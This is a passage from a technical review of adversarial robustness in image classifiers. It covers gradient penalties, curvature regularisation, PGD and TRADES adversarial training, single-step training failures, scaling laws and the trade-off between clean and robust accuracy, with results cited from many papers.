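Output smoothing changes the training targets instead. Label smoothing lowers the correct label's target below 100% and raises the others. With ten labels, the targets might be 91% for the correct label and 1% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct label's score is ln 91, or about 4.5, above the rest, whereas with ordinary targets the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two inputs, with the labels averaged in the same way, so predictions should change gradually between training examples. But the line between two photographs is only one of thousands of directions in which an input can change, and an attacker will usually choose a different one.

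*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) lists weight decay, mixup and label smoothing in its standard training recipe. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 84.19% but a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The experiment does not test the three methods separately, but it suggests that together they offer essentially no protection against a strong white-box attack.

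### A gradient penalty as approximate robust optimisation

Gradient penalties have a more direct connection to attacks. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the input. The largest value of g·δ within the budget is ε‖g‖∗, by the same dual-norm formula as for a linear score, with g in place of w. The worst-case loss is therefore approximately

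loss(x) + ε‖g‖∗.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, and the fast gradient sign attack gives the perturbation that achieves it. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that, to first order in ε, training on an equal mix of clean inputs and one-step adversarial examples is the same as adding a gradient penalty with weight ε/2, so the two methods are nearly the same for small budgets.

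Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. They trained copies of a small network with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the budget. All the methods gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. A network's average gradient size almost determined its vulnerability, whichever method was used to train it. However, the test budget was 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), about a sixth of the 8/255 common in tests on these images.

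They also found that gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and that the difference grew during training. A network can thus overfit a gradient penalty much as it overfits the ordinary loss.

Their theory also shows that the worst-case shift grows like √d, where d is the number of input values, rather than in proportion to d as estimated earlier. The earlier estimate would be true if the typical weight stayed the same size as d grew, but designers usually start training with weights whose typical size scales like 1/√d. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, the growth in the shift persisted after ordinary training, but strong enough PGD training removed it.

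### When the loss curves within the budget

The linear approximation fails if the gradient changes much between the original input and the edge of the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion to estimate the effect. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the label changes, and that ν is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label then has a length of at least

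(‖g‖₂/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1),

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the most curved direction.

Suppose c = 1, ν = 10 and the gradient points in that direction. If the gradient has length 1, the linear approximation puts the nearest adversarial example at a distance of 1, but the formula gives 0.36. If a penalty makes the gradient ten times smaller, the linear estimate rises to 10, while the formula gives only 0.44. Even with a gradient of zero, the formula would give only 0.45.

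The gradient of a network's loss can also shrink without the network becoming any more robust. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 88%, and training then multiplies all its scores by ten. Every predicted label and the distance to the decision boundary stay the same. But the probability of the correct label is now almost 100%, and the gradient of the loss at this input is more than five million times smaller, while the loss has become steep further away.

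This can cause gradient masking, where an attack fails because the gradient is useless, even though adversarial examples still exist. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw it in defensive distillation, an earlier defence. The gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the fast gradient sign attack usually left the images unchanged. The same networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse, on adversarial examples made for other models.

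Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much curvature matters by attacking a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, before and after a short period of extra training on adversarial examples.

| Network | Robust accuracy, one-step attack | Robust accuracy, PGD with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Extra training on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 56.9% |

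The one-step attack uses only the gradient at the clean image, while PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. A one-step test would therefore have overstated the ordinary network's robust accuracy by almost 38 percentage points. After the extra training, the gap was only about 4 points because the loss had become much less curved. The more robust network was therefore the more linear one. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since a nearly linear loss is harmless if its slope is small enough.

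Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then penalised curvature directly, measuring it by how much the gradient changed over a short step. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 36.3% with the penalty, 43.7% with adversarial training and 0.0% with ordinary training. In a larger network, it was 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training. They call the two methods comparable, although adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy in both networks.

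*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) instead penalises the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere within the budget. The paper reports the best robust accuracy of its time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and training on ImageNet that was five times faster than adversarial training. Finding the largest gap still requires a search within the budget. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) avoids this search by penalising an upper limit on the curvature over all inputs, calculated layer by layer. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, this limit is the sum of the layers' own curvature limits.

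### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Early evidence for gradient penalties as a defence was weak. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, mostly with one-step attacks. Their networks resisted adversarial examples made for other models but seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, applied the penalty to ImageNet. They replaced double backpropagation with a finite-difference estimate that needs less computation. Training took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and they called the results competitive with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cite this paper but say that no earlier gradient penalty had been competitive on ImageNet.

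Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, and trained it on only clean images with an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient of the loss. For comparison, they trained the same model on adversarial examples from three PGD steps at 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, under ℓ∞ budgets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 1/255 | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
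|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. Each batch of images still took about two and a half times as long as in ordinary training.

Several checks suggest that gradient masking does not explain the result. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%. The penalised model kept 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained model, but 54% under PGD run on the penalised model itself. If its own gradients were useless, PGD would be expected to be the weaker of the two attacks.

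The penalty seems to have worked here mainly because of the activation function. Many older networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Reducing a gradient penalty depends on how the gradient will change, but the derivatives of a ReLU network don't capture these jumps. GELU has a similar shape, but its slope changes gradually. In a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty, replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 6.82% to 30.00%. With adversarial training, the same change raised it only from 31.60% to 32.64%.

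Smoother activation functions do not always make a network more robust, though. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that robustness is best when the activation function's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10. This value is about 0.8 for GELU and effectively infinite for ReLU because of its sharp corner. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies how stable the explanations of a network's predictions are. It recommends smoother activation functions as a way to reduce curvature with less computation than a Jacobian penalty.

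A penalty can protect well against noise but poorly against an attack. In the linear approximation, shrinking the gradient shrinks both the typical shift from noise and the worst-case shift from an attack by the same factor. But for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the attack's shift starts out about 390 times larger than the shift from noise. The sevenfold reduction from weight decay on MNIST would help usefully against noise but do very little against an attack. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalty reduced the average ℓ2 length of the gradient about 93-fold, from 28.7 to 0.31, but lowered clean accuracy by more than six points.

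On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the penalty gave a robust accuracy of 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. But its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. This difference in clean accuracy may overstate the penalty's advantage, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' adversarially trained network of similar size had a clean accuracy of 79.4%.

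The remaining gap on ImageNet is consistent with the curvature problem. On clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained models have almost the same average gradient size and curvature. Along the path to an adversarial example, both quantities rise faster in the penalised model. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 only to 52.48% and reduced clean accuracy by another 1.5 points.

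Other penalties control the gradient's direction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a model to concentrate its gradients on the edges in each image, without limiting their size, and the model reached a robust accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255. *DeepDefense* (2025) aligns the gradient with the input itself so that, in the linear approximation, perturbations at right angles to the input do not change the loss. This argument does not cover perturbations in other directions, or losses that curve within the perturbation budget.

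*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises changes in the prediction along directions calculated from the network's own layers, and needs only one forward and one backward pass per update. But these directions describe the network only in the small region around the input where the network is exactly linear, while PGD can follow the loss gradient beyond that region.

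Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues matched adversarial training, reaching a robust accuracy of 56.49%, when they applied their penalty at adversarial examples instead of clean images. However, they started from the adversarially trained model and continued for only one pass through the data, so most of that robustness was probably there already. This version also requires the repeated search for adversarial examples that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

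## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it give?

Adversarial training carries out that search at every update of the network's parameters. It is robust optimisation with a separate budget for each training example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They chose this formulation because a solution would guarantee robustness within the budget. If no perturbation within the budget produces a high loss, no attack within it can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

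### One update, step by step

The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, train their networks this way. For each batch of images, one update works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −8/255 and 8/255 to every colour value.
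2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image.
3. Move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which should raise the loss.
4. If any value is now more than 8/255 from its original, pull it back to exactly 8/255. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten gradient steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the final altered image and the original label, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss.

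Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient stays positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient stays negative, the value reaches 92 after seven steps. Crossing the whole range takes eight steps, so ten are enough for any value to reach either end. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one fewer than a full crossing needs.

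Step 6 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the parameters would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. At an exact maximum, a tiny change in the perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss, so only the direct effect of the parameters matters. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLU has a corner and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

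### How close PGD gets to the worst case

The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. No known efficient method is guaranteed to find the highest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with none much higher than the rest. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

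The experiment can't rule out a much higher maximum that gradient steps rarely reach. The true worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss PGD finds, so training minimises only a lower bound on it. A low training loss is therefore good evidence of robustness against similar attacks, but it doesn't guarantee robustness against every allowed perturbation, which was the motivation for the formulation.

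Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network gave the following results at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, run on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, run on an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |

Adversarial examples made for an ordinary network barely affected the adversarially trained one, but an attacker with full access still succeeded on more than half of the test images. Results on MNIST were much better. With a budget of 0.3, clean accuracy was 98.8%, and robust accuracy was 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 random restarts. Accuracy fell sharply when the attack went slightly beyond the training budget of 0.3.

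Network size also mattered, because a robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each training image on the correct side of the boundary, not just the image itself, and this can require a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

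The main practical drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the backward pass in ordinary training takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so an ordinary update takes the equivalent of three. A PGD step takes the equivalent of about two, because it needs one forward pass and a smaller backward pass that computes only the gradient for the image. Ten steps plus the final update therefore take the equivalent of about 23 forward passes, nearly eight times as much computation as an ordinary update.

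### TRADES: a penalty found by an attack

PGD training applies one loss to the attacked image. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) instead split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is how often the classifier mislabels the original image. The boundary error is how often it labels the original correctly but an attacker can push the image across the decision boundary. The two add up to the robust error, which is 100% minus the true robust accuracy.

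Their method, TRADES, has one term for each. The version for several labels, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also uses, minimises

loss(x, y) + β × max over δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero if they are identical. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is regularisation because it penalises sensitivity, but computing it requires a worst-case search within the budget, as in robust optimisation. PGD does this search too, but it raises the divergence instead of the loss.

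Suppose a network choosing between two labels gives the correct label of one image a probability of 80%, which an attack reduces to 20%. For a second image, the probability is 20% with or without the attack. PGD training assigns both images the same loss, −ln 0.2, or 1.61. With β at 5, the TRADES loss for the first image is 0.22 + 5 × 0.83, or about 4.4. For the second it is 1.61, because the attack does not change the prediction and the penalty is therefore zero. TRADES thus gives more weight to predictions that an attacker can change. The penalty does not use the correct label, so a designer can also apply it to unlabelled images.

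For classification with two labels, Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also prove that no such bound can be tighter for all data distributions. The bound assumes that the inner maximum is computed exactly, so it is not guaranteed when PGD only approximates that maximum.

TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most 47% for the earlier defences that Zhang and colleagues cite, and won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. But its loss function may explain little of the ten-point improvement. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 using either TRADES or PGD training, then tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 46.50% with TRADES and 46.15% with PGD training in a small network,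 and 47.77% and 47.17% in a wider one.

### Robust overfitting

When to stop training can matter more than which of these two losses is used. Rice and colleagues, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), found that adversarially trained networks overfit much more than ordinary ones. In this effect, called robust overfitting, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling after a certain point while the loss on attacked test images rises.

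The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the parameters from an earlier point in training. For a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, this reduced robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD method could match the best methods of the time, so some of the apparent progress since 2017 came from comparisons with networks that had trained for too long.

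Designers have to choose the stopping point by attacking a separate set of held-out images during training, because choosing it on the test images would make the reported accuracy too high. The effects also seem closely tied to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Designers usually lower this rate in stages. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients grow faster on test images than on training images, which may be a related effect.

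### The collapse of single-step training

Taking one gradient step instead of ten saves computation. Teymourian and colleagues count two forward and two backward passes for a one-step update, compared with eleven of each for ten-step PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way with large perturbation budgets, the networks resisted the one-step attack well but had no robustness against PGD.

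In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter made single-step training work by starting each step from a random perturbation. The method can still fail through what they call catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. Too large a step, too many passes through the data or the wrong learning rates can all make this more likely. Because the drop is so abrupt, they recommend running PGD on a few training images during training and stopping when accuracy falls.

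In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), for example, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a CIFAR-10 network using the fast gradient sign method with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped, so anyone tracking only the one-step accuracy would have thought training was going unusually well.

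The cause is gradient masking, as Li, Wang and colleagues explain in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Teymourian and colleagues report a collapsed network that labelled 91.33% of images correctly after a one-step attack of size 5/255, but only 38.17% after one of size 3/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 5/255. Training had made the loss low in the narrow regions that a fixed step reaches, but it was high elsewhere within the budget. PGD found the high-loss regions and reduced accuracy to less than 0.2% at both sizes.

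### SORA's adjustable step

Teymourian and colleagues propose a remedy called SORA (second-order adaptive), which adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input before the step, g, and after it, g′. The step follows the direction p, which consists of the signs of g, so the loss rises at a rate of p·g when the step begins and p·g′ when it ends. These rates are equal if the loss is linear, but the second is lower if the loss curves downwards, in which case a longer step might pass the peak.

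If the loss followed a quadratic curve, a step of length α would put the peak at a distance of

α / (1 − p·g′/p·g).

For example, if the rate halves during the step, the peak is at twice the distance travelled. SORA replaces α with a fixed constant, averages the ratio over recent batches, and limits the result to twice the budget. For each colour value, it then draws a separate step between zero and this length, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed distance. Training computes both gradients anyway, so SORA needs almost no extra computation. The angle between the two gradients also gives an early warning. In one run, it began to change about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and PGD attacks visibly separated.

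The table shows average results for a small network on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255. N-FGSM is an earlier single-step method that adds more random noise.

| Training | Forward and backward passes per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 1 | 92.94% | 0.00% |
| Fast gradient sign | 2 and 2 | 83.80% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 2 and 2 | 79.05% | 43.95% |
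| SORA | 2 and 2 | 79.90% | 43.83% |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 and 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% |
| TRADES | 12 and 11 | 78.45% | 46.50% |

On this data set, SORA is about as robust as N-FGSM and roughly two points less robust than PGD training. Its adaptive rule selected the longest permitted step for almost all of training, so the step size hardly varied.

On PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes, SORA had a robust accuracy of 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 18.56% and 15.52%, and SORA's clean accuracy was almost eight points higher.

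Teymourian and colleagues say that SORA is the only fast method to match or exceed the best results in every setting they tried, but one of their experiments contradicts this. With a wide network on TinyImageNet, SORA's robust accuracy was 14.31% and N-FGSM's was 16.58%. They also emphasise that SORA used the same settings everywhere, but they chose two of these settings on PathMNIST, where its advantage is largest. When they raised the fixed constant in the step formula from 0.02 to 0.05 on that data set, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 19.90%. They searched for better settings for the competing methods too, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss on other data sets. SORA therefore seems to be an improvement for difficult data, though it may still need some tuning.

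### Can more data and larger networks close the gap?

By 2024 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, while ordinary classifiers had a clean accuracy close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the methods simply needed more computation. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Their main formula is

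loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and data set grow, but E remains however large they become.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the researchers used image generators to make more. They measured the quality of the generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are closer. Their seven sets of generated images had FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54, and B and E in the formula depend on the FID. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. Almost every image appeared only once per run, so the results measured the value of new data. All the networks were trained using TRADES with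 ten PGD steps. Each update takes about as much compute as 27 forward passes, nine times as much as in ordinary training.

The fitted formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on two image sets not used in the fitting. It did badly on the lowest-quality images, but a more complicated formula covering all seven sets led to similar conclusions. With good data, the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

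Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network, WideResNet-94-16, on 500 million samples. These included 300 million different generated images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, up from the previous best of 71.07%, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, so more real photographs may not be essential if the generator is good enough.

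The formula suggests that further growth will bring little, with robust accuracy levelling off near 90% even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. Training their best network took slightly more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of roughly a billion and could easily be wrong by a large margin. It also assumes the same training method and type of network. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will depend on more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

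### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that accuracy would stop near 90% instead of 100% because some attacks change what an image shows. They collected the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, tried to label them.

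The participants labelled the attacked images correctly 25 percentage points less often than the unaltered originals. Assuming they would have labelled correctly every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them.

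This undermines the usual assumption that a budget of 8/255 preserves the correct label. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the attacker was trying to fool a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Training may have the same problem, since it can penalise a network for giving an altered image the label that now fits it best. Bartoldson and colleagues report early evidence that attacks used in training produce such images.

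Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human average to 96.46%. Both corrected figures are probably too high, because nobody checked the 7,371 attacked images that the network labelled correctly, so invalid images were removed only from its errors. The human figure also assumes that people would label all 7,371 correctly. The human average comes from only three people, all members of the research team, so its close match with the predicted plateau could be partly a coincidence. Even after the correction, the network misclassifies about a fifth of the valid images, so ambiguous images explain only part of the gap.

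### Best results as of July 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its entries in July 2026, the leaderboard listed 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best entry, MeanSparse, uses the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network and had a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its clean accuracy was 93.6%, about six points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. A stronger attack than AutoAttack could lower any of these robust accuracies.

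CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is harder, and the 38 networks listed for it had an average robust accuracy of 32.12% at the same budget. The usual budget on ImageNet is half as large, at 4/255. The 30 networks listed for ImageNet averaged 46.69%, about nine points below Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin Transformer.

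## What does robustness cost in ordinary accuracy, and is the cost avoidable?

An adversarially trained network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs than an ordinary network. This matters because most inputs are unaltered. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, which passes many normal street signs and very few that someone has tampered with. If robust training makes the car worse at reading normal signs, its designer might be tempted to do without robustness.

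### The size of the gap

Papers on robust training rarely report how accurate an ordinary network of the same design would be, so Bunzel looked up these accuracies for the 186 robust models on RobustBench's four leaderboards. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average.

| Leaderboard | Robust models | Loss against the same or a related architecture | Loss against the same architecture only | Loss of the ten most robust models against the best ordinary model |
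|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. Only ten of the CIFAR-100 matches are exact, so the true average there could differ noticeably from 17.5 points. The ImageNet matches are all exact, but their ordinary accuracies come from an older training recipe, and a newer one might widen the gap. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also used extra training data, which probably hides some of the loss in ordinary accuracy.

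Training one architecture at several perturbation budgets gives a cleaner comparison. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with projected gradient descent (PGD) at five budgets and attacked each model with 20-step PGD.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack of 1/255 | CIFAR-10, attack of 8/255 | CIFAR-100, clean |
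|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 0.00% | 75.42% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 20.50% | 69.83% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 28.68% | 66.11% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 36.57% | 61.08% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 43.10% | 55.62% |

The network trained with the largest budget loses 11 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost 20 on CIFAR-100. It is also less accurate under small attacks than a network trained at 1/255, so too large a budget can reduce accuracy even when there is an attacker.

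On these figures, the network trained at 8/255 gets more CIFAR-10 images right than the ordinary one only if attackers alter more than about 20% of them. If every mistake is equally harmful, robust training is worthwhile only above that threshold. The threshold is lower if mistakes attackers cause are more harmful than ordinary ones.

### A task that forces a trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the cost may be unavoidable for some tasks. They construct an example with two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of features:

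- One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time.
- Each of d weak features is the label times a small number η, plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its noise is over 30 times its signal. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01 while the signal stays at 0.03. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, so it does better than the reliable feature.

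If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, they can move the centre of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, where it would be for the other label. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is almost unaffected, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

A cleverer classifier cannot escape this problem. Consider the inputs where the reliable feature indicates one label and the weak features come from the distribution for the other. Without an attack, these conflicts make up 5% of inputs, and the reliable feature is wrong in all of them. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of inputs, so it can side with the reliable feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. The attack turns the other 95% of inputs into conflicts that look just the same, except that the reliable feature is now right. The classifier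 still sides with it at most a fifth of the time, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. (It could get some of the remaining 5% right under attack, but only by making more mistakes on clean inputs, which would lower this limit.)

In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

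When p is 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. Using only the reliable feature gives 95% on both measures, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost five points. More training data would not help, because the limit applies to every possible classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a similar trade-off applies to image classifiers. An ordinary network uses any pattern that helps predict the label, including many faint ones that an attacker can reverse, and robust training stops it from using these. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists this among the main explanations for the trade-off.

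### Are images like this example?

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four data sets and found that it was larger than the usual perturbation budget. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031 (8/255). The ratio of distance to budget was smallest, about three, in SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, after they left out three duplicate or very noisy images.

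Yang and colleagues then prove that if all examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no perturbation smaller than r can fool. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. If a cat image is perturbed by less than r, it is still within r of the cats and, because it started at least 2r from every dog, more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still labels it "cat". Tsipras and colleagues' example does not meet this condition, because its bell curves overlap. Their attacker also needs perturbations as large as the distance between the two centres of each weak feature, whereas the perturbations usually allowed for images are much smaller than the distances between images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

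The proof is sound, but the measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. In a sample of 60,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, with 10,000 weak features, any two examples would differ widely in at least a few features by chance. The closest pair with different labels would therefore almost certainly be more than 4 apart. That is over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06, yet no classifier for this distribution can be both highly accurate and robust. A finite sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole distribution, but they expect close images to be too rare to matter in the test sets.

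Their training experiments are more informative. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under ten-step PGD, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 points. They then added dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both accuracies improved, the original network had not reached any unavoidable limit. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network with dropout reached 86.4% and the ordinary one 93.9%.

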